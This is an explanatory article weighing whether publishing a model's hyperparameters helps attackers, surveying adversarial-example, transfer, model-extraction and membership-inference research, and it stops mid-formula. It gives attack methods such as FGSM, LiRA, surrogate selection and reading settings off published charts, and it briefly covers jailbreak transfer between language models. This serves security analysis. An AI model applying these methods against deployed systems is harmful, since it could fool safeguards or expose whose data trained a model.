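# Does publishing a model's hyperparameters help attackers?

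## What are hyperparameters, and why might publishing them be a risk?

A hyperparameter is a setting that a machine-learning model's developer chooses, rather than one the model learns from data. Examples include the number of layers in a neural network and the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the model. Developers publish these settings so that other people can rebuild a model, check its reported results and judge whether it suits a purpose. Security agencies have warned that technical details of this sort can also help people who want to fool a model, copy it or find out whose data went into it. Whether that help matters depends on what those people could have done without it.

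A very small spam filter shows the difference between the two kinds of number. It gives each email a suspicion score based on how many links the email contains:

score = w × links + b

Here the weight w and the bias b are the parameters. *Linear regression*, a course page at the University of Milan, makes the same distinction between parameters, which training calculates, and hyperparameters, which the developer controls.

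Suppose the filter starts with w = 3 and b = 0, and a person has given an email with two links a score of 7. The filter predicts 6, one too low. Gradient descent, the standard training method, shifts each parameter in the direction that reduces the squared error, by an amount proportional to the learning rate. At a learning rate of 0.1, w rises to 3.4 and b to 0.2, and the prediction for that email becomes exactly 7. At 0.01, the prediction rises only to 6.1. At 0.3, it overshoots to 9, which doubles the error, and every further step doubles it again. The learning rate therefore has a large effect on training, but it isn't stored in the finished filter, so someone who receives w = 3.4 and b = 0.2 cannot read it from those values.

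The developer also has to choose the score at which the filter blocks an email, say 8 or more. That threshold is a hyperparameter too, since training doesn't set it. Knowing the threshold alone wouldn't tell a spammer how many links are safe, even though it seems like an obvious thing to hide. The spammer could find out without knowing the threshold by sending three test emails, with one, two and three links, and seeing that only the one with three links is blocked.

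### Four kinds of hyperparameter

Klein, Seeger and Archambeau write in their textbook chapter, *Hyperparameter Optimization*, that hyperparameters control either the learning algorithm or the structure of the model. That covers training and architecture, but a model in use has further settings that matter for security, so it helps to distinguish four kinds of setting.

| Kind | Examples | What the setting fixes |
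|---|---|---|
| Architecture | Model family, number of layers, hidden dimension | The structure that the weights fill |
| Training | Learning rate, batch size, number of epochs, optimiser | How the weights reach their final values |
| Inference | Temperature, decoding strategy, maximum input length | How the finished model turns an input into an answer |
| Defence | Decision thresholds, random seeds, watermark settings | When and how a safeguard acts |

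The hidden dimension is the number of values in each of a language model's internal vectors. Batch size is the number of training examples the model processes between updates to its weights, and the optimiser is the rule for calculating those updates from the model's errors. An epoch is one full pass through the training data. Temperature controls how random a language model's choice of the next word is, and the decoding strategy is the procedure for making that choice. A watermark is a statistical pattern in generated text or images that a detector can recognise later.

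Among the defence settings, the random seed is closer to a password than to a learning rate. It starts a random number generator, so anyone who has the seed can reproduce the "random" choices that a defence makes. Under Kerckhoffs's principle, a long-standing rule in cryptography, a system should stay secure when everything about it except the key is public.

Hiding a hyperparameter does not always make it hard to guess, and a default value is easy to guess. Klein and colleagues observe that practitioners often find hyperparameters by trial and error or leave them at their defaults.

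### What a release of weights gives away

Many developers let anyone download their model's weights, but users can't run the model without knowing how the weights fit together. For this reason, Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026), in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?*, include a full account of the architecture in their definition of an open-weight model, along with the weights and the code to run them. Developers often publish this information in a short configuration file alongside the weights. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, Raschka (2026) used such a file to draw the structure of Trinity Large, a 400-billion-parameter model from the start-up Arcee AI.

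The training settings can stay private, as the spam filter's learning rate did. According to *Instella* (2025), the report on a family of fully open language models, most open-weight developers don't disclose their optimisation hyperparameters, training data or pipelines. It names OLMo and SmolLM as exceptions that publish all of these. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes the same pattern for code and data. Its example is Meta, which releases the code for running its Llama models but not the code for training them.

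In *What Carries Forward?*, Islam and Zaman (2026) checked the documentation of 41 model releases against 24 criteria for disclosure about pretraining, the main stage of a language model's training. None of the 27 open-weight releases gave access to training code, while all 14 releases in the "open source/reproducible" group did. This is partly because access to training code helped determine which group a release belonged to. The criteria also do not cover learning rates specifically, so a developer could publish the learning rate in a technical report and still score zero on code. The trend over time is more informative. In 24 comparisons between one release and the next in the same family, the disclosure score fell 11 times and rose six times. The score for DeepSeek's releases fell from 6 out of 24 to 3.

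Whoever runs a model chooses its inference settings, such as temperature. That is the user if they have downloaded the weights, or the operator if the model is a closed service. Michaelov and colleagues note that closed services generally do not state their decoding strategy, though some let customers adjust part of it. They also note that operators rarely document the filters around closed models.

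Some disclosures cannot do harm because the information is already public. If a model's weights are public, publishing its number of layers gives an attacker nothing new. The open questions are whether it helps attackers to publish the architecture of a closed model, which may otherwise be unknown, or the training and defence settings of any model.

### The attacks, and what attackers know

Most of the concern is about three attacks. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) defines all three in a taxonomy for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

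An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a model gets it wrong. Researchers demonstrated them in 2004 against the simple linear classifiers in spam filters, and in 2013 two groups independently found an effective way to compute them for neural networks. In one well-known case, a model mistook altered stop signs for speed limit signs.

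Membership inference means working out whether a particular record was in a model's training data. This can cause harm even if the attacker learns nothing else. For example, if the training data came from a study of patients with a rare disease, learning that someone's record was in the data reveals their diagnosis.

In model extraction, an attacker sends many inputs to a model and uses the outputs to recover its architecture or weights, or to build a copy that performs about as well. Vassilev and colleagues point out that extraction is often a step towards other attacks, because an attacker who knows the architecture and weights can mount stronger ones. Attackers may therefore try to recover a model's hyperparameters as well as use them in attacks.

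The NIST taxonomy also sorts attacks by how much the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the system, which the definition says includes the training data, architecture and hyperparameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can only send inputs and read the outputs. Grey-box attacks cover everything in between. For example, an attacker might know the architecture but not the weights, or have the whole model but not the training data.

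When a developer publishes hyperparameters but keeps the weights private, a black-box attacker becomes a grey-box attacker, not a white-box one. The term "grey-box" covers everyone from an attacker who knows only the batch size to one who knows everything except the weights, so knowing that an attacker is grey-box is almost no help in judging how dangerous they have become.

Vassilev and colleagues report that black-box attackers, who see only a model's predicted labels or confidence scores, can still fool neural networks with adversarial examples. Some attackers query the model many times and use its answers to build the altered input. Others use a transfer attack, in which they prepare the input on a surrogate model of their own and then try it on the target. Most membership inference attacks in the research literature also assume a black-box attacker.

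### The BSI's warning

Germany's Federal Office for Information Security (BSI) has set out the arguments for and against disclosure. Müller, Lazar and Heck present them in a short paper, *Transparency of AI Systems*, and the full version is BSI's 2024 white paper of the same name, written for the agency's stakeholders.

Müller and colleagues define transparency broadly, as providing information about an AI system through its whole life cycle, from planning to decommissioning, and about its "ecosystem", which includes the provider, the development process and the supply chain. The purpose is to let everyone the system affects assess it against their own needs. They did not tie the wording to any particular technology, so that it would not go out of date. This also leaves open which technical settings anyone should publish, and the word "hyperparameter" does not appear in the paper.

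They count security among the benefits of openness. It can reveal vulnerabilities and unwanted behaviour early, and it can speed up the response when something goes wrong, because people know who is responsible. Their best argument is that developers now often build on models somebody else trained, and if safety-critical information about the base model is missing, they may unknowingly carry its weaknesses into their own product. A developer who withholds details from attackers also withholds them from the people who would have to fix the problem.

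A later passage warns that information about a system's architecture or how it functions can reveal new attack vectors, meaning new ways to misuse or compromise it. Attackers can also use a list of the system's known limitations to steer it into situations where it fails. A dishonest provider can abuse the trust that transparency creates by publishing false information, for example by presenting a safety-critical application as one that isn't.

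Müller and colleagues propose a need-to-know rule, which they compare to the data minimisation principle in European privacy law. They say developers should disclose "as much information as necessary, but no more than strictly required", judging each use case separately and taking particular care with safety-critical information. OWASP, a software-security community, likewise advises developers in its *General controls* to limit access to technical details that could help attackers.

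The warning is plausible, and an agency can advise caution without a laboratory result. But the passage on dangers cites no experiments or other sources. The only empirical study among the paper's references is an analysis of model documentation, which the paper cites to suggest that transparent models attract more downloads. Of the four kinds of hyperparameter, the warning mentions only architecture. Training, inference and defence settings are covered only if they count as information about how the system functions. The need-to-know rule is also hard to apply, because a developer weighing an outside researcher's need for the learning rate against the danger of publishing it needs some idea of how big that danger is, and the paper doesn't provide one.

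### The attacker's gain from disclosure

One can put the size of the danger as a subtraction:

gain from disclosure = success with the published setting − success of the best attack without it, at equal cost

Suppose a mail provider runs a large neural-network spam filter and is deciding whether to publish its architecture. Spammers can send 1,000 test emails before the provider blocks their accounts. If they know the architecture, they can train a good surrogate model and get 64 out of every 100 spam emails past the filter. Without it, their best attack gets 58 through, so publishing the architecture raises their success rate by 6 percentage points.

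Now suppose a research team tests the same filter in a white-box setting, with access to the weights, and gets 97 out of 100 through. That figure is alarming and relevant to how fragile the filter is, but it does not measure the effect of publishing the architecture, because the team also had the weights, which the provider was never going to publish. Even the 39-point difference between 97 and 58 reflects the combined value of everything a white-box attacker knows. Vassilev and colleagues state that researchers study white-box attacks mainly to test a system against the worst case, and such attacks are the right tool for that purpose.

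The second number in the subtraction is just as easy to get wrong. If the provider compared the 64 with a low-effort attack that gets 20 emails through, the gain would look like 44 points, mostly because so little effort went into that attack. The best attack without disclosure may well include guessing the architecture or trying several common ones.

It matters to compare attacks that use the same number of test emails, because a disclosure can save opponents effort without improving the best result they can reach. If the opponents could also have reached 64 without the architecture by sending 1,500 test emails, publishing it saved them 500 emails. That saving is worth a good deal if the provider blocks accounts at 1,000 emails, but very little if the provider doesn't count them.

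If the published information is true, the gain cannot be negative, because an attacker can ignore the information. An experiment that shows a negative gain did not use the setting in the best way. The gain also depends on the attacker's goal. Knowing the architecture could be worth 6 points to someone who wants spam delivered and nothing to someone who wants to know whose emails the provider used for training.

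## How much do known hyperparameters help an attacker fool a model?

The 6-point gain for the spammers was invented. Researchers have measured real gains, mostly for image classifiers and mostly with transfer attacks. Knowing a target's hyperparameters is most obviously useful in transfer attacks, because the attacker can use them to build a closer surrogate.

### How a transfer attack works

To fool an image classifier, an attacker can download or train a surrogate model, alter an image until the surrogate misclassifies it, and then try the image on the target. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) adopts a strict version in which the attacker sends the target nothing until the image is ready, so a limit on queries doesn't stop them.

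The simplest way to alter the image is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). A model's loss is a measure of how wrong its answer is. Training lowers the loss by changing the weights, while FGSM raises it by changing the image:

x′ = x + ε × sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label and L is the surrogate's loss. The gradient ∇ₓL measures how quickly the loss rises as each pixel gets brighter. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves up or down by the same small amount, ε. A larger ε fools models more often but is easier for people to notice.

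Suppose an image has four pixels, the target's gradient is (0.5, −0.2, 0.1, −0.4) and ε is 0.1. An attacker who has the target's weights moves the pixels up, down, up and down, which raises the target's loss by about 0.1 × (0.5 + 0.2 + 0.1 + 0.4) = 0.12. An attacker whose surrogate has the wrong sign for the third pixel still raises it by about 0.10. But if the surrogate's gradient is positive for all four pixels, the attacker moves every pixel up, and the effects on the target's loss cancel out.

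So the surrogate doesn't need the target's weights, but its gradients have to point in roughly the same direction. Andreina, Zimmer and Karame (2024), in *On the Robustness of Distributed Machine Learning against Transfer Attacks*, derive a formula for this. For a small alteration of total length ε (measured as ordinary distance, not pixel by pixel as in FGSM), it comes to:

rise in target's loss ≈ ε × S × (length of the target's gradient)

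S is the cosine similarity between the two models' gradients. It is 1 when the gradients point the same way, as in a white-box attack, and 0 when they are at right angles.

Hyperparameters shape the function a model learns, so two models with the same settings may have similar gradients. Some settings seem to matter much more than others. In *Can Adversarial Examples Be Parsed to Reveal Victim Model Information?*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023) built 27 versions of a small image classifier and tested attacks from each on the others. Attacks from models with one common activation function (the formula each artificial neuron applies to its input) generally transferred poorly to models with a different one. The proportion of weights that were zero made much less difference.

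### What attackers manage without the settings

An attacker can train a useful surrogate while knowing very little about the target model. *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2016) describes an attack on a digit classifier hosted by MetaMind, an online service that didn't reveal the architecture or the training method. The researchers drew 100 digits on a laptop trackpad, had the classifier label these and several thousand synthetic variations, and trained a surrogate on the labels. They then used the surrogate to alter images, and the classifier got 78.72% of the altered images wrong. When they started with 150 digits from a standard test set instead, it got 84.24% wrong.

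Other early attacks did as well or better. *Transferability in Machine Learning* (2016) reports error rates of 96.19% for a model on Amazon's service and 88.94% for one on Google's, after only 800 queries. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) describes an attack that fooled an online image classifier without knowledge of its model or training data.

The MetaMind researchers also tested how much the surrogate's architecture mattered, using a target they had trained themselves. A surrogate with the same architecture as the target produced a 75.74% error rate, while eight with other architectures produced between 43.48% and 65.95%. The researchers concluded that architecture had a limited impact on the attack. That seems too dismissive, because the matching surrogate beat the best of the other eight by almost 10 percentage points and their average by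 18. However, the test used crude alterations, with ε at 0.4 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, and the task was recognising digits, which is much simpler than recognising photographs.

### Inferring the settings, then attacking

*Towards Reverse-Engineering Black-Box Neural Networks* (Oh et al., 2017) tested whether an attacker can infer a model's settings from its answers and whether knowing those settings improves the attack.

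For the first half, they trained 10,000 digit classifiers with different settings. They threw out those with less than 98% accuracy and combined some of the others into ensembles, which gave them 11,282 models. They then trained another classifier, which they call a metamodel, to predict a model's attributes from its answers. It predicted 12 attributes, of which eight concerned the architecture, two the optimisation process and two the training data.

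Oh and colleagues trained the metamodel on 5,000 of the classifiers and tested it on 1,000 others. Given a classifier's answers to 100 ordinary images, it identified 73.4% of the attributes correctly on average, compared with 34.9% by chance. It was best at identifying structural features. For example, it was right 94.9% of the time about whether the network had a max-pooling layer, which shrinks the image inside the network. It also identified the optimiser 71.8% of the time and the batch size 50.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% by chance for both. All the classifiers had the same learning rate, so the experiment didn't test whether an attacker could infer it.

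These figures depend on the target returning a probability for every digit. When it returned only its top answer, average accuracy fell to 39.5%, barely above chance. Accuracy rose to 80.1% when the attacker specially designed the query images and read all the probabilities. Other ways to recover settings include algebra on a model's outputs and measurements of its hardware.

The second half of the study used 19 downloadable classifiers from five architecture families, such as ResNet and DenseNet, all built for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The metamodel had to infer only the family, and with 100 queries it was right 90.4% of the time, compared with 20% by chance. Oh and colleagues then used other members of that family to create altered images and tested those images on the target.

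When the attackers didn't know the target's model family, they prepared the images using one model from each of the five families, and the targets misclassified 82.2% of them. The rate rose to 85.7% when the attackers inferred the family and 86.2% when they were told it. It was 100% when they had the target's own weights.

Knowing the family therefore raised the misclassification rate by 4 points, which closed about 22% of the gap between the attack without this knowledge and the white-box attack (4.0 out of 17.8 points). This was a small improvement to an attack that mostly worked already. The targets misclassified about 31% of the photographs before anybody altered them, and the attack without the family added around 51 points to that. The result also rests on only 100 photographs, so for any one target, 4 points means four photographs.

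The gains behind this average vary widely between families. Attacks from within the family beat the mixed attack by 12 points for ResNet and 10 for DenseNet, but by only 3 and 2 for two versions of the VGG family. For SqueezeNet, they did 6 points worse. There were only two SqueezeNet models, so setting one aside as the target left Oh and colleagues with a single surrogate. An attacker who knew the family could still use the mixed attack, so the true gain for SqueezeNet is zero rather than minus 6.

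In this experiment, publishing the model family would gain an attacker who could otherwise infer it half a point (86.2 instead of 85.7) and save them 100 queries. The gain could be nearer 4 points if the service revealed too little for the attacker to infer the family, for example because it returned only a top answer.

### Reading the settings off a published chart

An attacker might not need to query a model to learn its settings. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Words*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2023) inferred settings from t-SNE plots and loss plots, which often appear in research papers. A t-SNE plot is a scatter diagram that puts images close together if the model represents them similarly. A loss plot graphs the model's error during training.

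For each of three image datasets, Zhang and colleagues trained 2,250 shadow models, which are models an attacker trains to imitate how the target might have been trained. They drew a chart for each model, taught an image classifier to recognise the model's settings from the chart, and tested the classifier on charts from 750 other models per dataset. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, the classifier identified the architecture from a t-SNE plot 77.1% of the time out of six options, the optimiser 96.1% of the time out of two, and the batch size 60.5% of the time out of four. When the attacker knew the other settings, accuracy on architecture rose to 92.8% with t-SNE plots and 95.3% with loss plots.

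The method works much less well when the attacker doesn't have data like the target's. A classifier trained on CIFAR-10 charts identified the architecture of models for SVHN, a set of house-number photographs, only 22.9% of the time, compared with 16.7% for guessing.

Zhang and colleagues inferred the architecture, optimiser and batch size of SVHN models from t-SNE plots alone. To test whether these settings were useful, they attacked the models with FGSM on 1,300 images, using a shadow model with the inferred settings as the surrogate. At the smallest alteration they tried (ε = 0.1), the targets misclassified 54.1% of the images, compared with 50.6% when the surrogate was a randomly chosen shadow model and 61.6% in the white-box attack.

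The inferred settings closed about 32% of the gap (3.5 of 11.0 points). The improvement was similar at the two larger alterations (3.5 and 3.0 points), but those tests probably share the same quirks of the same models. Results varied widely across ten repetitions, by plus or minus 9.2 points for the random surrogate and 6.5 for the inferred one. If the repetitions were independent, a difference of 3.5 points is about one standard error, which is weak evidence of any improvement.

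| Misclassification rate | Oh and colleagues, ImageNet | Zhang and colleagues, SVHN (ε = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|
| Without the target's settings | 82.2% | 50.6% |
| With inferred settings | 85.7% | 54.1% |
| With known settings | 86.2% | Not tested |
| White-box | 100% | 61.6% |
| Share of the gap closed | 22% (known), 20% (inferred) | 32% (inferred) |

The 32% isn't really comparable with the 22%. FGSM takes a single step and is weak even with the target's weights, so the gap in the SVHN column is small and any improvement is a larger share of it. The baseline is also weak because it picks one shadow model at random, while an attacker with 2,250 of them could combine several, as Oh and colleagues did.

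The SVHN figure may be too low, however, because Zhang and colleagues' attacker was often working from wrong information. Given its accuracy on each setting, and assuming the errors were independent, it would have had all three right for fewer than half of the targets. Publishing the true settings would have removed those mistakes. The experiment also doesn't show which of the three settings helped, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to worry about publishing the batch size or only about the architecture.

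### Whether the target has a defence

Developers can train a model to resist adversarial examples, usually by including such examples in its training data. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2025) studies what an attacker gains from knowing whether a developer has done something like this. The experiment is much larger than the two above, with nine attacks and 181 models.

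Attacks worked better when the surrogate and the target were both defended or both ordinary. Attacks built on ordinary surrogates lowered the accuracy of defended CIFAR-10 models by 2.5 points on average, while those built on defended surrogates lowered it by 7 to 9 points. For one of the stronger attacks, using a defended surrogate instead of an ordinary one increased the drop from 3.4 points to 17.2. *RobustBlack* (2024) reports the same pattern. Against a well-defended ImageNet model, one attack succeeded 8.16% of the time with a defended surrogate and 0.53% with an ordinary one.

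The increase from 3.4 to 17.2 points is a weaker argument for keeping defences secret than it looks, because the 3.4 comes from an attacker who guessed wrong. Fenaux and colleagues also used two games to model what happens when the attacker guesses well. In one, the developer and the attacker choose without seeing each other's choice. In the other, the attacker chooses a surrogate after seeing whether the developer has defended the model. The difference in the attacker's expected success between the two games is how much disclosure helps the attacker.

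For each attack taken separately, the attacker gained between zero and 1.04 percentage points from knowing the hyperparameters. When the attacker could also choose among the nine attacks, the gain was zero on CIFAR-10 and 0.18 points on ImageNet. On CIFAR-10, the developer's best choice is always to defend the model, so a competent attacker picks a defended surrogate without being told. On ImageNet, secrecy helps a little, but only if the developer unpredictably runs an undefended model about 12% of the time, which few developers would want to do for so small a benefit.

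Fenaux and colleagues present any gain for the attacker as support for the view that transparency can damage security, since the attacker learns only whether there is a defence. That is fair, and publishing which defence it is, and its settings, could well help the attacker more. But developers tend to make predictable choices, which an attacker can guess, and I expect this to reduce many of those gains too.

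### Can a learning rate tell the attacker which attack to use?

The clearest evidence on training settings comes from Zimmer and Karame (2025), in *Tuning for Two Adversaries*. They trained image classifiers with different learning rates, batch sizes and other settings. They then attacked each classifier with a transfer attack, which used ten surrogate models with various architectures, and a query-based attack, which could send the target up to 500 queries per image.

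Lower learning rates improved robustness to transfer attacks by up to 64%, and higher ones improved robustness to query-based attacks by up to 28%. Both figures are percentage points, and both come from a group of three models that vote on the answer, each with its own share of the training data. The pattern also holds for a single model on CIFAR-10:

| Learning rate | Accuracy on unaltered images | Transfer attack succeeds | Query-based attack succeeds |
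|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 83% | 52% | 87% |
| 0.001 | 89% | 69% | 80% |
| 0.01 | 93% | 99% | 78% |
| 0.1 (default) | 95% | 100% | 74% |

Zimmer and Karame explain this by the model's smoothness, meaning how gradually its loss changes as the image changes. Training at a low learning rate tends to produce a less smooth model. Its gradients align poorly with those of a typical, smoother surrogate, so transfer attacks tend to fail. But smaller changes to the image can alter the model's answer, which helps an attacker who can search for such changes by querying the model.

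Judging by the table, an attacker could use a published learning rate to decide which attack to use. An attacker who saw 0.0001 would choose the query-based attack and succeed 87% of the time instead of 52%. At 0.1, they would choose the transfer attack. This is an inference from Zimmer and Karame's results, since they did not test an attacker who chooses this way.

Even so, knowing the learning rate probably helps an attacker only a little. An attacker who doesn't know it can try the transfer attack first, which takes one query per image, and use the other 499 queries for the query-based attack if that fails. An attacker who can't send repeated queries has to use a transfer attack whatever the learning rate is. Knowing the learning rate would help most when a failed attempt has serious consequences for the attacker, for example if the operator notices and blocks the account.

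A published learning rate could also help the attacker train a better surrogate. All of Zimmer and Karame's surrogates had default settings, so the 52% is the success rate of an attacker who did not try to match an unusual target. If matching the learning rate restored the attack to full strength, the success rate could rise by as much as 48 points, and the protection would depend on keeping the setting secret. Matching might not help that much, because two models that are both far from smooth can still have very different gradients. An attacker who doesn't know the learning rate could also train surrogates at several rates and combine them. A developer who wants an accurate model is unlikely to choose 0.0001 here, since it lowers accuracy by 12 points.

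The earlier study by Andreina and colleagues looks like stronger evidence that training settings matter. They compared ordinary ensembles with ensembles in which the learning rate, momentum and weight decay were tuned separately for each model. (Momentum and weight decay also affect how the weights change.) On CIFAR-10, a statistical analysis linked separate tuning to a 34.5-point improvement in robustness to transfer attacks. Varying the architecture, optimiser or learning-rate schedule made no significant difference.

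However, the separately tuned models also trained on separate parts of the data, while each model in the ordinary ensembles trained on all of it. Zimmer and Karame's results suggest that this difference in data could account for much of the improvement. At the default learning rate, seven models with separate data kept 63% accuracy under a transfer attack, while seven with the full data fell to 0%. On FashionMNIST, a set of clothing pictures, Andreina and colleagues found no significant effect from separate tuning.

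### Choosing surrogates today

Recent attacks often make up for not knowing the target by using many different surrogates. In *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a different four models at each step of the attack, drawn from a pool of 20 downloadable image models. This gave 8.5% higher transferability than existing attacks with the same amount of computing. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (2026) used surrogates whose gradients differed from one another as much as possible to design camouflage meant to fool any object detector.

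These methods improve the best attack available without disclosure, so publishing the architecture helps an attacker less. A closely matched surrogate can still be useful, and *Quantifying the Risk of Transferred Black Box Attacks* (2025) recommends that organisations test their models against at least one very similar surrogate and one very different one. Some targets also clean up an image before classifying it. According to *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026), a poorly chosen surrogate can lead the attacker to alter pixels that this cleaning step smooths over, so knowing the details of the step might help the attacker.

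An attacker may find published hyperparameters harder to use against a large language model. Oh and colleagues needed about five minutes to train each digit classifier, so an attacker who knew the hyperparameters of one could easily train another with the same settings. Few attackers could afford to do that for a leading language model, even with a complete list of its hyperparameters. The rest would have to choose a surrogate from the models they can download.

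A downloaded model that shares a hyperparameter with the target isn't necessarily a good surrogate. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) tested three groups of language models, where the models in each group had the same hidden dimension. It optimised a "soft prompt", a sequence of 80 vectors that goes into the model in place of words, to make one model answer harmful requests. The vectors were the right size for the other models in the group but didn't seem to work on them. Jailbreaks written as ordinary text, which are prompts that get a model to do what its developer trained it to refuse, do transfer between models.

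One possible explanation is that transfer depends on how models represent text internally. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) hypothesizes that a jailbreak is more likely to transfer between two models if they represent the same prompts as similar to each other. Two models can do this even if their hidden dimensions differ, so a list of architecture settings may be a poor guide to which surrogate will work. An attacker would probably benefit more from learning which downloadable model a company had adapted for its product, because they could use that model as the surrogate. None of these language-model studies compares attacks with and without the target's published settings, so they don't show how much those settings help.

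## Do published hyperparameters expose the training data?

An attacker can test whether a record was in a model's training data by imitating the training with and without that record, then checking which version behaves more like the target. Published training settings look more useful for this than for fooling a model, because they are part of the process the attacker is trying to imitate. The attacker also needs data similar to the target's training data, and most researchers assume the attacker has it.

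### The likelihood-ratio attack

The standard attack of this kind is the likelihood-ratio attack (LiRA), which Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) introduced in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles*. For a single record, it works like this:

1. The attacker draws many random datasets from their own data and trains a shadow model on each. Half of the datasets include the record and half leave it out.
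2. They give the record to every shadow model and note p, the probability the model assigns to the correct answer. They convert p to a score, ln(p / (1 − p)), because these scores roughly follow a normal distribution and raw probabilities don't.
3. They fit one normal distribution to the scores from models that trained on the record, and another to the scores from models that didn't.
4. They give the record to the target, calculate its score s, and compare how likely that score is under each distribution:

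Λ = N(s; μ_in, σ²_in) / N(s; μ_out, σ²_out)

Here μ and σ² are the mean and variance of each distribution. If Λ is above a threshold, the attacker concludes that the record was in the training data.

Suppose the shadow models' scores average 4 with the record and 1 without it, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. The target gives the correct answer a probability of 0.98, which is a score of 3.89. That score is about 65 times as likely if the target trained on the record as if it didn't, so the attacker has good evidence that it did.

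Now suppose the attacker trained the shadow models for too many epochs, which made them more confident about every record and raised the two averages to 6 and 3. The target's score of 3.89 is now closer to the "without" average, so Λ falls to 0.16 and the attacker wrongly concludes that the record was not in the training data. The settings matter because LiRA compares the target's confidence with what is normal for models trained in the same way.

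Carlini and colleagues used CIFAR-10 to test how much wrong guesses about a model's training setup weaken an attack. Guessing the wrong optimiser or using a slightly wider or narrower version of the right network made little difference. In a separate test on downloaded models, attacking a ResNet-34 with shadow models built on two other ResNet architectures reduced the share of training examples identified from 5% to 4%.

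Data augmentation mattered most. It means training on flipped, shifted or partly masked copies of each image as well as the original. An attacker who knows which copies the developer used can train better shadow models and query the target with the same kinds of copies. Using 18 versions of each image instead of one raised the share of members the attack found from 5.6% to 8.4%.

### Why success rates of a few percent matter

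These percentages are true-positive rates, the share of training records that the attacker correctly identifies. They look low because the researchers allowed a false-positive rate (the share of other records that the attacker wrongly flags) of only 0.1%.

Suppose 1,000 people out of 100,000 are in a medical dataset. An attack with a false-positive rate of 10% would wrongly flag 9,900 people as members, so even if it found all 1,000 members, more than 90% of its flags would be false alarms. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it would wrongly flag 99 people. If it also found 8.4% of the members, 84 of the 183 people it flagged would be in the dataset, making the attack far more useful to an attacker.

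Average accuracy can hide this difference. Carlini and colleagues tried a simple attack that treats a record as a member if the model's loss on it is low. It was right about 60% of the time on an equal mix of members and non-members. But among the 1% of records with the lowest losses, where the attack should have been most reliable, it was right only 48% of the time. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it found no members.

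A low true-positive rate is an average over records, and some records are far more exposed than others. Jälkö, Pradhan and colleagues (2026), in *On Reliability of Membership Inference Vulnerability Evaluation*, cite an experiment in which the average was 4% but the rate for a single record reached 99.9%. They also found that the usual way of testing these attacks exaggerates the danger, because researchers draw all the shadow datasets from one fixed pool. The shadow models' scores then vary too little, which makes the two distributions look easier to tell apart than they really are. This is a reason to trust comparisons between attacks more than the absolute rates.

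### Attacks without the training settings

Pradhan, Tobaben and colleagues (2025) tested disclosure most directly, in *Hyperparameters in Score-Based Membership Inference Attacks*. They studied transfer learning, in which a developer adapts a model trained on a large public dataset to a smaller, sensitive one. They adapted two image models, a ResNet and a vision transformer, using 50 or 100 images per class from CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100 (a similar collection with 100 classes).

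They considered attackers with three levels of knowledge:

- The attacker knows the architecture and the hyperparameters.
- The attacker knows the architecture but not the hyperparameters.
- The attacker knows neither.

All three attackers have data like the target's and can see its confidence scores. They also know which hyperparameters the developer had to choose and the range of plausible values. In the main experiments, the unknown hyperparameters were the learning rate and batch size.

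An attacker who doesn't know these could tune every shadow model to be as accurate as possible, on the assumption that the developer did the same. Pradhan and colleagues compared this with a new method, which tries to make the shadow models behave like the target:

1. The attacker tunes models on several of their own datasets, which gives them a list of candidate settings.
2. They train one or more shadow models with each candidate.
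3. They run the target and the shadow models on the same data and fit a normal distribution to each model's losses.
4. They choose the candidate whose distribution is closest to the target's on average, and use it for all the shadow models in a LiRA attack.

The measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two normal distributions is:

D = ½ × [(μ_S − μ_T)² / σ_S² + σ_T² / σ_S² − ln(σ_T² / σ_S²) − 1]

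T stands for the target and S for the shadow model. If the two distributions are identical, D is zero. If they have the same spread but their means are one standard deviation apart, D is 0.5. If they have the same mean but the shadow model's losses have twice the standard deviation, D is about 0.32. D is therefore higher when the shadow model is too confident or not confident enough, and also when its confidence varies too much or too little.

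At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, matching the target's losses worked about as well, on average, as knowing the settings. Tuning for accuracy found only a quarter as many members:

| How the attacker chooses the shadow settings | Members found, relative to knowing the settings | Models trained |
|---|---|---|
| Copies the target's settings | 100% | 128 |
| Matches the target's losses | About 100% | 447 |
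| Tunes each shadow model for accuracy | 25% | 2,560 |

The 25% in the bottom row is a poor measure of what publishing the settings would give away, because it comes from an attacker who did 20 times as much training as necessary and made poor use of it. Pradhan and colleagues suspect that this attack failed because every shadow model ended up with different settings, which spread out the scores and made the "with" and "without" distributions overlap. The matching method uses one set of settings throughout, and the learning rate it chose was usually close to the target's.

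The average also hides some cases where knowing the settings helped. Against a ResNet adapted to CIFAR-10 with 50 images per class, an attacker using matching found 88% as many members as one who knew the settings. Matching also became less effective when the attacker didn't know the number of epochs, which could be anything from 1 to 200. Pradhan and colleagues describe the true-positive rate as "0.62× lower" than before, which could mean a fall of either 38% or 62%. Publishing a complete training recipe might therefore help an attacker more than the main result suggests.

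Attackers may not need to find the right settings if they can copy the target's behaviour more directly. *Imitative Membership Inference Attack* (2025) describes training models to mimic the target, and reports that this takes less computation and is more effective than using ordinary shadow models. This probably reduces the value of published settings further, although that depends on how closely an attacker can imitate the target without them.

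### The price of hiding the settings

Hiding the learning rate and batch size does make the attack more expensive. An attacker who knows them only has to train M shadow models. Pradhan and colleagues give the number for an attacker who uses the matching method as:

(C × T) + C × (N − 1) + M − N

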